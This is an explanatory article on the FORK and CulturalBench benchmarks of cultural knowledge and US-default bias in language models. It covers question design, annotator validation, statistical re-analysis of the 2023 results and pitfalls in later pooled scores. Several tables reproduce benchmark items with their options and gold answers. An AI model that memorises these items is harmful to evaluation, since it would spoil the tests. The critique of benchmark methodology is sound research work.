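# FORK and CulturalBench: two tests of cultural knowledge and cultural bias in language models

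## What do FORK and CulturalBench test?

FORK and CulturalBench are benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, about everyday customs in different parts of the world. Researchers put the questions to language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it) and score the answers. FORK, short for Food ORiented cultural commonsense Knowledge, has 184 questions about eating and dining. Palta and Rudinger (2023) built it to find out whether models take a US setting for granted. CulturalBench covers more of daily life. Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built it to measure how much models know about customs in many countries, and their enlarged version, published in 2025, has 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions. Both benchmarks are in English.

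### Commonsense question answering

FORK takes its format from commonsense question answering, an older kind of test in which a program answers questions without a text to look things up in. The questions require only what most people take for granted about objects, places, causes and each other. For example, someone who hears that Simon noticed the sound of a lawn mower will assume that the mower was near him and probably outdoors.

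Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, turned this into 12,247 multiple-choice questions. They started from ConceptNet, a database of links between everyday concepts. They showed paid online workers one concept, such as "river", and three others that had the same link to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". Each worker then wrote three questions, each with only one of the three concepts as its answer. One question was where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and its answer was "waterfall". "Bridge" and "valley" then served as distractors, or wrong options. The worker added two more distractors (here "pebble" and "mountain"), taking one from ConceptNet and making up the other.

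BERT-large, the best model Talmor and colleagues tried, got 55.9% of the questions right. People got 88.9%, and guessing among the five options would give 20%. Much of the difficulty came from the wrong answer options. When the researchers replaced the hard ones with random concepts, BERT-large got 92.3%.

Water falls into an upright cup under a waterfall in any country, but other questions of this type have less universal answers. Talmor and colleagues checked 100 of their questions by hand and found that 15 relied on social conventions, which differ from place to place.

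Decades before CommonsenseQA, researchers tried to write common sense down themselves. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975) proposed that a program could follow simple stories using scripts, which describe the normal chain of events in a familiar situation. A program with a restaurant script can read that John ordered a hamburger and found it tasteless, and infer that he sat down first. Schank and Abelson's *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) described SAM, a working program that used scripts in this way. Schank's restaurant script covers entering, ordering, eating and leaving. In the last scene, the customer asks for the check, tips the waitress, pays the cashier and leaves.

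Palta and Rudinger point to the tip in Schank's script, because diners in many countries do not customarily leave one. Schank regarded only the eating and the payment as essential, so a version without a tip would have fitted his theory. But the sequence he described as normal was American, and it did not identify the tip as an American custom. A program that relied on it would infer that diners left a tip even in a country where nobody tips. Later researchers gathered common-sense knowledge from online workers and large collections of text, and Palta and Rudinger warn that these sources can also introduce local assumptions.

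### One question from each benchmark

Palta and Rudinger illustrate FORK's design with a question about when soup is eaten. The two possible answers are before the main dish, which fits the United States, and after the main dish, which fits China. The question comes in three wordings.

- **Underspecified:** "While eating, when does one drink soup?" Nothing indicates a country.
- **Implicit:** the same question about Cantonese seafood soup. The dish hints at China.
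- **Explicit:** the same question with "in China" or "in the United States" added.

The two answers stay the same throughout, so if a model changes its choice, the cause is the wording.

One question in CulturalBench is "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?" The four options include "Tissue" and "Book". The answer is "Tissue", because people there put down a packet of tissues to keep a seat. The question makes the setting clear, but a model that didn't learn this fact in training has to guess.

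### Cultural knowledge and cultural bias

The Singapore question tests cultural knowledge. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers on culture and language technology, uses that term for the ability to recall, understand and use what texts contain about a culture. It notes that a researcher could test this ability without a quiz, for example by asking a model for a kosher recipe and marking pork as a factual error. FORK and CulturalBench use only quizzes. Both measure cultural knowledge by accuracy, which is how often a model picks the answer that people from a named country or region accept as customary there.

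Cultural bias concerns how a model treats one culture compared with another. Palta and Rudinger call a question-answering system culturally biased if either of these holds:

1. On questions whose answer depends on the culture, the system systematically prefers answers that fit one cultural setting over answers that fit others.
2. On questions that state the setting, the system is systematically more accurate for some settings than for others.

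Any benchmark that reports results by country, including CulturalBench, can reveal unequal accuracy, which reflects unequal knowledge. Researchers need underspecified questions like FORK's to detect whether a model prefers one setting when the question leaves the setting open. CulturalBench's questions can't detect this preference because they name the place or people they are about. A model has a US default if it tends to answer underspecified questions as if they were set in the United States.

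A model can default to US customs even when it can state the Chinese ones correctly. Suppose it correctly answers the soup question with "after the main dish" when the question mentions China and "before the main dish" when it mentions the United States. When the question names no country, the model must choose between the two. If it chooses "before", and consistently makes the American choice on other underspecified questions, it meets the first condition for bias without any gap in its knowledge. Training it on more facts about Chinese meals would not obviously help, since it already has the relevant fact.

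By contrast, a model that answers "before" to every wording gets the explicit question about China wrong. If the pattern repeats, the model also shows bias of the second kind. Its answer to the underspecified question is harder to interpret, because it may have assumed an American setting or may lack knowledge of any other custom. FORK therefore needs explicit questions alongside the underspecified ones.

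How much harm a US default does probably depends on who is asking. The American answer to the soup question probably suits an American, but not someone in Guangzhou who types the same English words.

More recent models also lean towards the United States when no place is given. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how people in 90 societies rate 150 everyday scenarios. Each scenario paired a behaviour, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, with a particular situation. They then asked each model to rate the same scenarios with no society named. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second closest.

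The ratings matched those of real Americans less closely. When Eriksson and colleagues compared the ratings given when no society was named with survey results from 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model. So these models default to their own picture of the United States, which is partly wrong. Their knowledge of other places also had large gaps. All four models put the differences between societies at less than half of what the survey measured.

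### Countries as a stand-in for cultures

Palta and Rudinger quote a definition of culture that includes beliefs, laws, arts and habits, but they limit FORK to food and sort its questions by country to keep the task manageable. Researchers commonly narrow culture in this way. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* and found that researchers either left culture undefined or defined it very generally. They relied instead on proxies that are easier to specify. Some proxies identify whose culture is being studied (a country, a religion, an age group) and others identify a part of life (food, kinship, etiquette), and FORK uses one of each, country and food.

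Palta and Rudinger treat country as only a "coarse-grained proxy" for culture. They write that cultures have no clear boundaries, that several countries can share a custom, and that customs can vary within a country. They chose country labels because these at least allow a comparison between the United States and elsewhere. They accept that what they measure as a bias towards the United States could equally be a bias towards Canada, to the extent that Canadians share the customs in question. The Chinese volunteers who checked FORK found that some practices did not hold in their home regions, though they did elsewhere in China.

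Chiu and colleagues were also limited by Prolific, the online platform for paid research participants where they recruited their checkers. They selected checkers by nationality and by where they had mainly lived before the age of 18. Prolific offered no finer division for most countries, but it did for the United Kingdom and the United States, so a question about a Welsh custom could go to people living in Wales. The researchers acknowledge that elsewhere the labels may miss the diversity within a place. Hong Kong has its own label, separate from China's, which is why the benchmark covers "countries and regions". Some questions are about a narrower group than their label, such as one about how young Yoruba people greet their elders, which counts towards Nigeria.

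In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) criticize the whole practice. They argue that nations are political units and culturally mixed. Of the 57 papers they examined, 36% used nationality as a proxy, and in 28% the researchers conceded that their proxy was too coarse to show variation within a group. Adilazuarda and colleagues, who are less critical, find the usual contrast between "Western" and other cultures sociologically problematic but useful for showing that models represent non-Western practices poorly. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) similarly describes proxies as "partial windows" onto how people live and communicate.

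The objection seems more serious for CulturalBench. FORK is mainly meant to detect a bias towards American answers, and a rough division into American and other customs is nearly enough for that. But a CulturalBench question about India has one answer, or one set of answers, that counts as correct for the whole country.

### Gold answers, chance levels and scoring

To score a model, researchers compare its choice with the gold answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct. Benchmark makers settle on gold answers in different ways. In CommonsenseQA, the gold answer was the one the question's writer intended, provided that at least one of two checkers also picked it. Palta worked out FORK's answers from web searches, blog posts and travel guides. For CulturalBench, at least four out of five people from the place had to select the same option. Either answer to FORK's underspecified questions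 would be right somewhere, so for these Palta and Rudinger counted how often a model chose the American one.

The chance level is the average score from blind guessing. It is 50% for FORK, which has two options per question, and 25% for CulturalBench-Easy, the version in which a model picks one of four options. In CulturalBench-Hard, the model judges each of the four options true or false and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. Guessing each answer at random would achieve this (1/2)⁴ of the time, or 6.25%.

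The same percentage can therefore mean different things. A score of 60% is ten points better than guessing on FORK's explicit questions and almost ten times the guessing rate on CulturalBench-Hard. Every FORK question pairs an American option with a non-American one, so a model that knew nothing about China and guessed would get about half of the Chinese questions right. A model that gets far fewer than half right is favoring the American option.

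The main features of the two benchmarks compare as follows.

| | FORK | CulturalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 184 questions | 1,696 questions |
| Options per question | 2 | 4 |
| Regions | 11 countries; 169 questions concern China, the United States, Japan or India | 45 countries and regions |
| Topics | Food only: utensils, tipping, general dining customs | 17, including food, greetings, religion and the workplace |
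| Question writers | One researcher, Palta | People drawing on experience of their own cultures, with AI help |
| Checkers | 6 in all: two each from the United States, China and India | 5 per question, from the place concerned |
| Scoring | Share of American answers on underspecified questions; accuracy on implicit and explicit ones | Easy: one choice among four options. Hard: four true-or-false judgements, all of which must be right |

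## How was FORK written, and who checked it?

Shramay Palta wrote all 184 FORK questions by hand, using web searches, blogs and travel guides to research the customs. Each question has one American and one non-American option. The work was slow, so Palta and Rudinger wrote many questions about a few countries, which they expected to give more robust results than covering more countries with fewer questions each.

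Travel writing is a convenient but not neutral source of customs. Travel writers tend to pick customs that will surprise visitors, and they have little reason to mention that a custom is old-fashioned or limited to one region. The quality of FORK therefore depends heavily on the people who checked it afterwards.

### Themes and templates

Each question is about eating utensils, tipping, or general customs, such as how much noise to make in a restaurant. Palta wrote many of the questions from templates, keeping the sentence and changing the dish, city or country.

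Some questions open with a sentence that sets the scene. *CookingSense* (Choi, Gim and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a database of cooking knowledge, quotes one that starts "A man went to a restaurant and ordered Sweet and Sour Pork" and then asks what he reached for once he had put some of the food in his bowl. The question names no country, so a model has to infer a Chinese setting from the dish and presumably choose chopsticks. This inference isn't very safe, because restaurants all over the world serve sweet and sour pork, and diners in many of them might well use a fork.

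Palta and Rudinger's poster about FORK links to a public dataset, and someone else has uploaded the questions to Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. The following questions come from that upload.

| Question | Options | Gold answer | Country label | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is customary to eat food with what? | fork and spoons; hands | fork and spoons | US | Underspecified |
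| It is customary to eat food with what in China? | fork and spoons; chopsticks | chopsticks | China | Explicit |
| What is encouraged at restaurants? (reworded) | burp/slurp loudly; not make too much noise | not make too much noise | US | Underspecified |
| What should one do in an American restaurant? (reworded) | not make too much noise; burp/slurp loudly | not make too much noise | US | Explicit |
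| A woman pays her bill at a restaurant in Delhi. What is customary? (shortened) | leave a tip; not leave a tip | leave a tip | India | Explicit |

The first two questions differ in their answer options as well as in the words "in China". The first offers hands as the alternative to forks and spoons, and the second offers chopsticks. A model that chooses forks for the first and chopsticks for the second may be reacting to the options rather than the country. The India version is a better comparison for the first question because it also offers hands.

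The restaurant questions have looser wording. "An American restaurant" could mean a restaurant in the United States or one elsewhere that serves American food. "Burp/slurp loudly" combines two habits, and someone might accept slurping noodles but not burping. In another version, about what one is encouraged to do in a restaurant in China, a Chinese person could reasonably reject both options.

The Delhi question has a different problem because its gold answer is also the American custom. A model that always assumes an American setting gets it right, so the question can't reveal a US default. The Hugging Face upload contains at least one more entry of this kind, labelled India, with the same options and gold answer.

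FORK's templates repeat often. The upload's two answer-option columns contain only 26 and 27 different texts across 184 questions, so each text appears about seven times on average. FORK therefore probably tests far fewer than 184 separate customs.

### Countries and question types

Palta and Rudinger labelled every question with a country. The labels and question types combine as follows.

| Country | All questions | Underspecified | Implicit | Explicit |
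|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 66 | 0 | 41 | 25 |
| United States | 58 | 31 | 14 | 13 |
| Japan | 28 | 0 | 6 | 22 |
| India | 17 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Seven others | 15 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 184 | 31 | 70 | 83 |

The seven other countries are the United Arab Emirates (four questions), France, Germany, Italy, South Korea and Saudi Arabia (two each), and Kazakhstan (one). These are too few questions to measure what a model knows about any one of the countries.

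China accounts for 41 of the 56 implicit questions about places outside the United States, but only 25 of the 70 explicit ones. If a model does better on the explicit questions, that could be because they name the country or because fewer of them are about China.

All 31 underspecified questions are labeled "US", although by definition they are not about any particular country. The label describes the question together with its American answer. This doesn't distort Palta and Rudinger's analysis, because they only count how often a model gives that answer. But the upload lists the American option as the correct answer to these questions, so anyone who uses it to calculate ordinary accuracy will give models credit for defaulting to the US, which is the bias FORK is meant to detect.

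Choi and colleagues may have done this. They included FORK in a larger test of cooking knowledge and reported a single accuracy figure for each system. Their best FORK result, 58.70%, is 108 out of 184, so they must have counted the 31 underspecified questions. If they treated the American answers as correct, a model that chose the non-American option on all 31 would score only 83%, even if it answered the other 153 questions correctly.

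### The validation study

Six people checked FORK by answering its questions, choosing between two options as the models did. Two were from the United States, two from China and two from India. Five were graduate students and one was a professor. All six were colleagues of Palta and Rudinger, who worked at the University of Maryland, so the four from China and India were probably living in the United States. Palta and Rudinger then measured how much the two people from each country agreed.

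| Annotators from | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 1.0 |
| China | 96.96% | 0.93 |
| India | 76.47% | 0.52 |

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which both people chose the same option. It can make agreement look stronger than it is, because two people who each flipped a coin would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

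Chance agreement is how often the two people would agree if their choices were unrelated, given how often each picked each option. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. For the Indian pair, the reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.51. Their kappa is (0.765 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.52, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

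Both measures compare the annotators with each other, not with the gold answers. Palta and Rudinger write that both American annotators "disagreed on the same question", but the two had 100% agreement with each other, so both must have rejected the same gold answer. The 96.96% for China is likewise the Chinese annotators' agreement with each other, not the share of gold answers they confirmed. Palta and Rudinger do not report that share for any country.

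### What the annotators objected to

The Indian annotators disagreed about tipping, and the feedback was that tipping customs vary across the country. Both may have been right about the places they knew. The Chinese annotators found that some practices were true in other regions but not their own.

The question about Cantonese seafood soup may have a regional problem of this kind. Palta and Rudinger associate the answer "after the main dish" with China. But according to Blacksmith Books' Hong Kong dining guide, *HK Unveiled At the restaurant* (2016), people have soup first at an informal meal and partway through a formal banquet, and any soup served last is sweet. If the guide is right, the supposedly American answer fits an ordinary Cantonese meal, and the answer key may understate the cultural knowledge of a model that chooses it. One guidebook is thin evidence. Soup may well come last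 elsewhere in China, but the question's only clue to the setting is the word "Cantonese", so customs elsewhere do not settle the answer.

Some other benchmarks also have disputed gold answers. In *Publications*, a list of papers with abstracts, Palta describes a 2024 study by a team that included both of FORK's creators. The team took 250 questions from two commonsense benchmarks and collected 5,000 judgements of how plausible the answer options were. For more than 20% of the questions, the option that people rated most plausible was not the gold answer. These questions were more likely to have problems such as ambiguity. The study averaged 20 judgements per question, while FORK had at most a few.

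### Which questions went unchecked

Palta and Rudinger do not specify which questions each annotator answered, but the Chinese and Indian pairs very probably answered only the questions about their own countries. FORK has 66 questions about China, and agreement on 64 of them would give the reported 96.96%, if the figure was cut to two decimals rather than rounded. It has 17 questions about India, and agreement on 13 of them would give the reported 76.47%. No whole number of agreements out of all 184 questions would give either percentage. The American pair's 100% would fit any number of questions, but they presumably also answered only the questions about their own country.

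On this reading, the Indian annotators disagreed on four questions. Kappa is imprecise with so few questions. One more agreement would have raised it from 0.52 to about 0.64. The totals of 66 and 17 also match the published benchmark, which suggests that Palta and Rudinger kept the disputed questions.

All six annotators came from the United States, China or India, so 43 questions had no annotator from the country concerned. Of these, 28 are about Japan and 15 are about the seven countries with only a few questions each. Palta and Rudinger say they chose cultures based on their own backgrounds and those of colleagues who could give feedback or check the data, but FORK has more questions about Japan than about India, and no annotator came from Japan.

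In a table comparing CulturalBench with earlier benchmarks, Chiu and colleagues list all 184 FORK questions as verified, with two annotators per question. The FORK paper describes only asking annotators "to answer questions in FORK", which a reader could easily take to mean all of them. If each pair of annotators answered only its own country's questions, the correct figure is 141 out of 184, or 77%. Chiu and colleagues do note that FORK, unlike CulturalBench, had no majority vote to filter out disputed questions.

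If only the American pair answered the underspecified questions, the study shows at most that two Americans give American answers when a question names no country. It doesn't show how Chinese or Indian people would answer. They might choose their own customs, or assume that a question in English is about an English-speaking country. Researchers could have compared their answers with how often a model chooses the American one.

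### The limits that Palta and Rudinger state

Palta and Rudinger acknowledge that their pool of annotators was small. They write that a larger and more diverse group would reflect more perspectives within each country and reduce the risk of bias or inaccuracy in the data. They do not expect their results to generalize to every country. They warn that researchers who describe cultures, especially cultures other than their own, risk oversimplifying them and leaving out minorities.

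The FORK paper warns that the test can show that a model is culturally biased but cannot prove that it is free of bias. A model could do well on all 184 questions and still assume an American setting when someone asks about weddings or school holidays. It could also have learned the few food customs that FORK repeats but not many others.

A wrong gold answer can also make an unbiased model look biased. If Cantonese diners usually start with soup, a model that answers accordingly gets a question about China wrong and appears to favor the United States. The validation study reports only how well the annotators agreed with each other, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. Because the questions are built from templates, a single mistaken custom may appear in several of them with different dishes or cities. Errors matter most for countries with few questions, such as India, where each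 question is worth almost six percentage points.

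## Do models fall back on US customs in FORK, and how firm is that finding?

In 2023 Palta and Rudinger gave FORK to seven language models and concluded that models default to US customs when a question names no country. Their counts support this strongly for two models, weakly for three, and not at all for the other two. Researchers have since run FORK on much newer models, but they reported only a single percentage for each, so their results can't show whether these models also default to US customs.

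### The 2023 experiment

Palta and Rudinger tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. All date from 2021 or earlier. They are encoders, which turn text into numbers that another component can use to score possible answers. They do not write replies as a chatbot does.

The researchers first fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on CommonsenseQA to teach them to pick one answer from a list. The models then had to choose one of two options for each FORK question, and could not ask which country the question was about.

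The table gives results as percentages, and each column heading includes the number of questions. The first column of figures shows the share of American answers, and the others show accuracy.

| Model | Underspecified, US answers (31) | Implicit, US (14) | Implicit, non-US (56) | Explicit, US (13) | Explicit, non-US (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90 | 79 | 30 | 100 | 23 |
| BERT-large | 84 | 71 | 27 | 92 | 34 |
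| BERT-base | 71 | 50 | 54 | 69 | 39 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 71 | 43 | 48 | 77 | 61 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 71 | 64 | 50 | 77 | 60 |
| RoBERTa-base | 55 | 64 | 48 | 38 | 64 |
| DistilBERT | 48 | 29 | 54 | 69 | 54 |

RoBERTa-large chose the American answer to 28 of the 31 underspecified questions (90.32%). It got all 13 explicit questions about the United States right, but only 22.85% of those about other countries. It usually picked the American custom even when the question named China or Japan. BERT-large behaved similarly.

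DistilBERT and RoBERTa-base did not fit the pattern. Of the 31 underspecified questions, DistilBERT chose the American answer to 15 and RoBERTa-base to 17, both close to an even split. DistilBERT also did worse on implicit questions about the United States than on those about other countries. On explicit questions, RoBERTa-base got 64% right for other countries but only 38% for the United States.

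Palta and Rudinger think the bias probably comes from the models' English pretraining text, much of which was written for Americans. This can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large were pretrained on the same text. The questions in CommonsenseQA may also have taught the models some American assumptions. All seven models were trained on those questions, so the experiment can't separate the two sources.

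Palta and Rudinger also suggest that naming a country helped the models work out the setting. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy on non-US questions was 44% when the setting was implicit and 48% when it was explicit. But fewer of the explicit questions are about China, where the models did worst. On Chinese questions alone, accuracy was lower when the question named the place (37%) than when it only implied it (42%), and six of the seven models showed this drop. This removes most of the evidence that naming a country helped, though it doesn't show that naming China did harm, because the explicit and implicit questions are not matched pairs.

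### Preference or ignorance?

RoBERTa-large got only 16 of the 70 explicit non-US questions right, when guessing would get about half. Guessing would produce a score that low about three times in a million. BERT-large got only 2 of the 25 explicit questions about China right. Something about the American options must have led the models to choose them, because ignorance alone does not produce scores this low.

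Accuracy on non-US questions therefore mixes two things: how well a model fits its answer to the country, and how strongly it prefers the American option whatever the country. The results for US questions make it possible to separate them. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on US questions and *b* its accuracy on non-US questions. On US questions it chooses the American option at the rate *a*, and on non-US questions at the rate 1 − *b*, since every wrong answer there is an American one. Giving both groups equal weight,

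share of American choices = (a + 1 − b) / 2 = 50% + (a − b) / 2

The model's tilt, or how far its share of American choices exceeds 50%, is thus half the gap between the two accuracies. Their average, (a + b) / 2, measures how well the model fits its answers to the setting. A model that always chose the American option would average 50%, the same as one that guessed at random, but its tilt would be +50 points instead of zero.

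| Model | Explicit, average accuracy | Explicit, tilt | Implicit, average accuracy | Implicit, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 61.4% | +38.6 | 54.5% | +24.1 |
| BERT-large | 63.3% | +29.0 | 49.1% | +22.3 |
| BERT-base | 53.9% | +15.3 | 51.8% | −1.8 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.5% | +8.5 | 57.1% | +7.1 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 69.2% | +7.7 | 45.5% | −2.7 |
| DistilBERT | 61.8% | +7.5 | 41.1% | −12.5 |
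| RoBERTa-base | 51.4% | −12.9 | 56.3% | +8.0 |

On explicit questions, RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT have almost the same average, about 61% and 62%, so they were about equally good at fitting their answers to the country. DistilBERT's much higher accuracy on non-US questions (54% against 23%) comes almost entirely from its smaller tilt toward US answers. Non-US accuracy alone would suggest, probably wrongly, that RoBERTa-large knew far less about other countries.

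The two DeBERTaV3 models come closest to having knowledge of foreign customs but defaulting to American ones. They have the highest averages on explicit questions and only a small tilt, yet each gave 22 American answers to the 31 underspecified questions. But an average of 69% on the explicit questions is still far from complete knowledge.

No model averaged above 57% on implicit questions. The models seem to have either made little use of the dish as a clue to the country or not known the custom that went with it.

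These figures are rough. There are only 13 explicit US questions, so one different answer would move a model's tilt by almost four points. The formula also assumes that the gold answer to every non-US question is the non-American option, which is false for at least two Indian questions about tipping. This may partly explain why BERT-large got 8 of the 11 explicit questions about India right but only 2 of the 25 about China.

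A model may also favour American options without assuming that the setting is American. In one FORK pair, the options are "not make too much noise" and "burp/slurp loudly". A model could choose the first because it sounds polite, or because such phrases are more common in English. FORK's answer texts repeat so often that a few preferences like this could produce a large tilt towards American options. That tilt would still be cultural bias by Palta and Rudinger's definition, which concerns only which answers a model prefers, but a developer trying to fix it would need to know the reason for the preference.

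### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Palta and Rudinger tested each model's answers to the underspecified questions against an even split. The p-value is the probability that random choices would give a result at least as lopsided, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. With 31 questions, a model needs at least 22 American answers for a significant result. The exact two-sided p-value is about 0.03 for 22 answers and 0.07 for 21.

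Five models passed, but three of them, BERT-base and both DeBERTaV3 models, had exactly 22 American answers and would have failed with one fewer. For a model with 22, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of American answers is about 53% to 84%, so its default to US customs could be anywhere from negligible to strong.

Testing seven models also makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.007. Only the results for RoBERTa-large and BERT-large then remain significant. All five remain significant under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The evidence for the three borderline models is therefore suggestive but weak.

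The comparisons between US and non-US accuracy are less secure than the paper implies. Palta and Rudinger report using chi-squared tests, which check whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain. They found significant results for five of the seven models on implicit questions and for all seven on explicit ones, but they do not specify which table of numbers they tested. The obvious choice is a table counting right and wrong answers, with one row for US questions and one for non-US questions. Anyone can reconstruct this table, because the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions. The table below gives the p-values from repeating the test on these counts, along with exact p-values for the underspecified questions.

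| Model | Underspecified | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | below 0.001 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| BERT-large | below 0.001 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| BERT-base | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.08 (more accurate on non-US) |
| DistilBERT | 1.00 | 0.09 (more accurate on non-US) | 0.32 |

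This test gives two significant results on implicit questions and three on explicit ones, compared with the five and seven that Palta and Rudinger report. BERT-base's explicit result is borderline, since Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small samples, gives it a p-value of about 0.065.

One possible explanation is that the researchers entered the percentages into the test as if they were counts out of 100. A chi-squared test on those numbers, without the usual correction for small tables, gives exactly the published pattern, with significant results on implicit questions for every model except BERT-base and DeBERTaV3-base, and on explicit questions for all seven. The match could be a coincidence, since other calculations might give the same pattern. If the researchers did use percentages as counts, they treated 13 or 14 US questions as 100, which greatly overstated the evidence.

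Even if the published p-values are right, two of the results reported as significant do not support a bias towards the United States. RoBERTa-base was more accurate for other countries on explicit questions, and so was DistilBERT on implicit ones.

The tests also assume that the questions are independent. Many FORK questions come from the same template, and a model that picks forks over chopsticks for one dish will probably do so for the next. Suppose, for illustration, that the 31 underspecified questions were worth only ten independent ones. A model with 22 American answers would then have the equivalent of 7 out of 10, which gives a p-value of 0.34. RoBERTa-large's 28 answers would be equivalent to 9 out of 10, with a p-value of 0.02, and would no longer pass the Bonferroni threshold. A proper analysis would group the questions by template and test whether the preference holds across groups.

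The seven models are also not independent of each other. They were trained on the same set and answered the same questions, and DistilBERT was trained partly to match BERT's outputs. If five models favor the American answer, they may all be responding to the same quirks in FORK's wording.

Finally, an even split may not be the right standard for an unbiased model. People in Europe and Latin America also eat with forks, and restaurants in many countries expect quiet diners. A model that gave the world's most widespread custom would therefore choose some American answers. The binomial test can show that a model does not choose at random, but the model may choose American answers for reasons other than their being American.

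The evidence is strongest for RoBERTa-large and BERT-large, which chose American options on every type of question, often even when the question named another country. Their results pass every test in the table. The 2023 experiment is much weaker evidence that models in general fall back on US customs.

### Newer models and the problem with a single score

Larger studies have since tested newer models on FORK. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose which language to write their reasoning in before answering. They had models work through the same questions in English and in another language, then trained them on the reasoning that led to the better answer. For questions about customs, the other language was one associated with the culture concerned.

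The study illustrates the idea with a CulturalBench question about what to avoid during the Ghost Festival in China. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, reasoned in English and chose getting a haircut. After the x1 training, it reasoned in Chinese, cited a belief about water spirits, and correctly chose swimming.

Ye and colleagues used FORK and CulturalBench to measure the effect on cultural questions. They ran each model three times and reported the average. Some of their FORK scores are below.

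| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | not reported | 74.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.83% | 78.80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.26% | 81.88% |
| Qwen3-32B after x1 training | 79.17% | 82.61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.64% | 73.73% |
| Qwen3-4B after x1 training | 75.18% | 78.08% |

Of FORK's 184 questions, 31 are underspecified and have no correct answer, so these are not ordinary accuracy scores. Ye and colleagues do not mention the question types or explain how they scored the underspecified questions, but they must have included them. A score of 74.46% is 137 out of 184, and no whole number of correct answers over three runs of the other 153 questions would give it. They very probably followed the answer key in FORK's data files and counted American answers as correct, as Choi and colleagues may have done.

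Pooled accuracy of this kind rewards the wrong behavior, because a model can earn a perfect score only by choosing the American answer to all 31 underspecified questions. A model that knew every custom tested and had no US default, splitting its answers evenly on those questions, would score about 92%.

Second, most of the remaining questions are about countries other than the US. Going by the country labels, a program that always chose the non-American option would get 126 of the 184 questions right, or 68.5%, compared with 31.5% for always choosing the American option. (The Indian tipping questions change these figures by about a percentage point.) The model o4-mini-high got only 11 more questions right than a program that always chose the non-American option would.

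Very different models can therefore get the same score. The next table shows how accurate each model must have been on the other 153 questions if it gave the American answer to all of the underspecified questions, or to none of them.

| Model, with thinking | Pooled score | Accuracy on the other 153 if always American | Accuracy on the other 153 if never American |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 74.46% | 69% | 90% |
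| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.80% | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.88% | 78% | 98% |

Qwen3-32B may have had a complete US default and moderate knowledge, or no US default and almost perfect knowledge. o4-mini-high scored lower but could still know more than Qwen3-32B, as it would if it had no US default and Qwen3-32B had a complete one.

The benefit of the x1 training is unclear for the same reason. Qwen3-4B with thinking improved by 4.35 points, or eight questions, but it may have either recalled more foreign customs or given more American answers to questions that named no country. The score could also hide a benefit. If thinking in Chinese made a model less likely to assume an American setting, it would score lower on the questions that named no country.

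Ye and colleagues have better evidence from CulturalBench, where every question has a setting. With thinking, Qwen3-14B rose from 78.24% to 81.58% after the training, although Qwen3-32B gained less than one point. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 89.16% on CulturalBench, compared with 81.26% for Qwen3-32B, but it was three points behind Qwen3-32B on FORK. This reversal may reflect a difference in the models' knowledge of food, since the two benchmarks cover different topics, or a difference in how often they default to US customs.

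In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) took models trained to reason about science and mathematics in English and varied how long the models could reason before answering. Longer reasoning improved their mathematics scores but substantially lowered their FORK scores. The researchers attribute this to overthinking, in which a model reasons its way out of a correct answer. They too report only overall accuracy. If their scores include the underspecified questions, the drop could also reflect less bias, because a model that reasons for longer may take into account that people elsewhere eat differently and give up the American answer.

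The CulturalBench paper makes a different mistake. In a table comparing benchmarks, Chiu and colleagues list FORK's "Best Model Performance" as 74.7%, with a note that this is an average for BERT-type models. The figure matches the seven models' average on the 13 explicit questions about the United States, the group on which they scored highest. It is not the best model's score, and it doesn't cover the whole benchmark. On explicit questions about other countries, the same models averaged 48%. If all 184 questions are included and American answers to the underspecified ones are counted as correct, the models average 53% and the best, DeBERTaV3-large, scores 60%.

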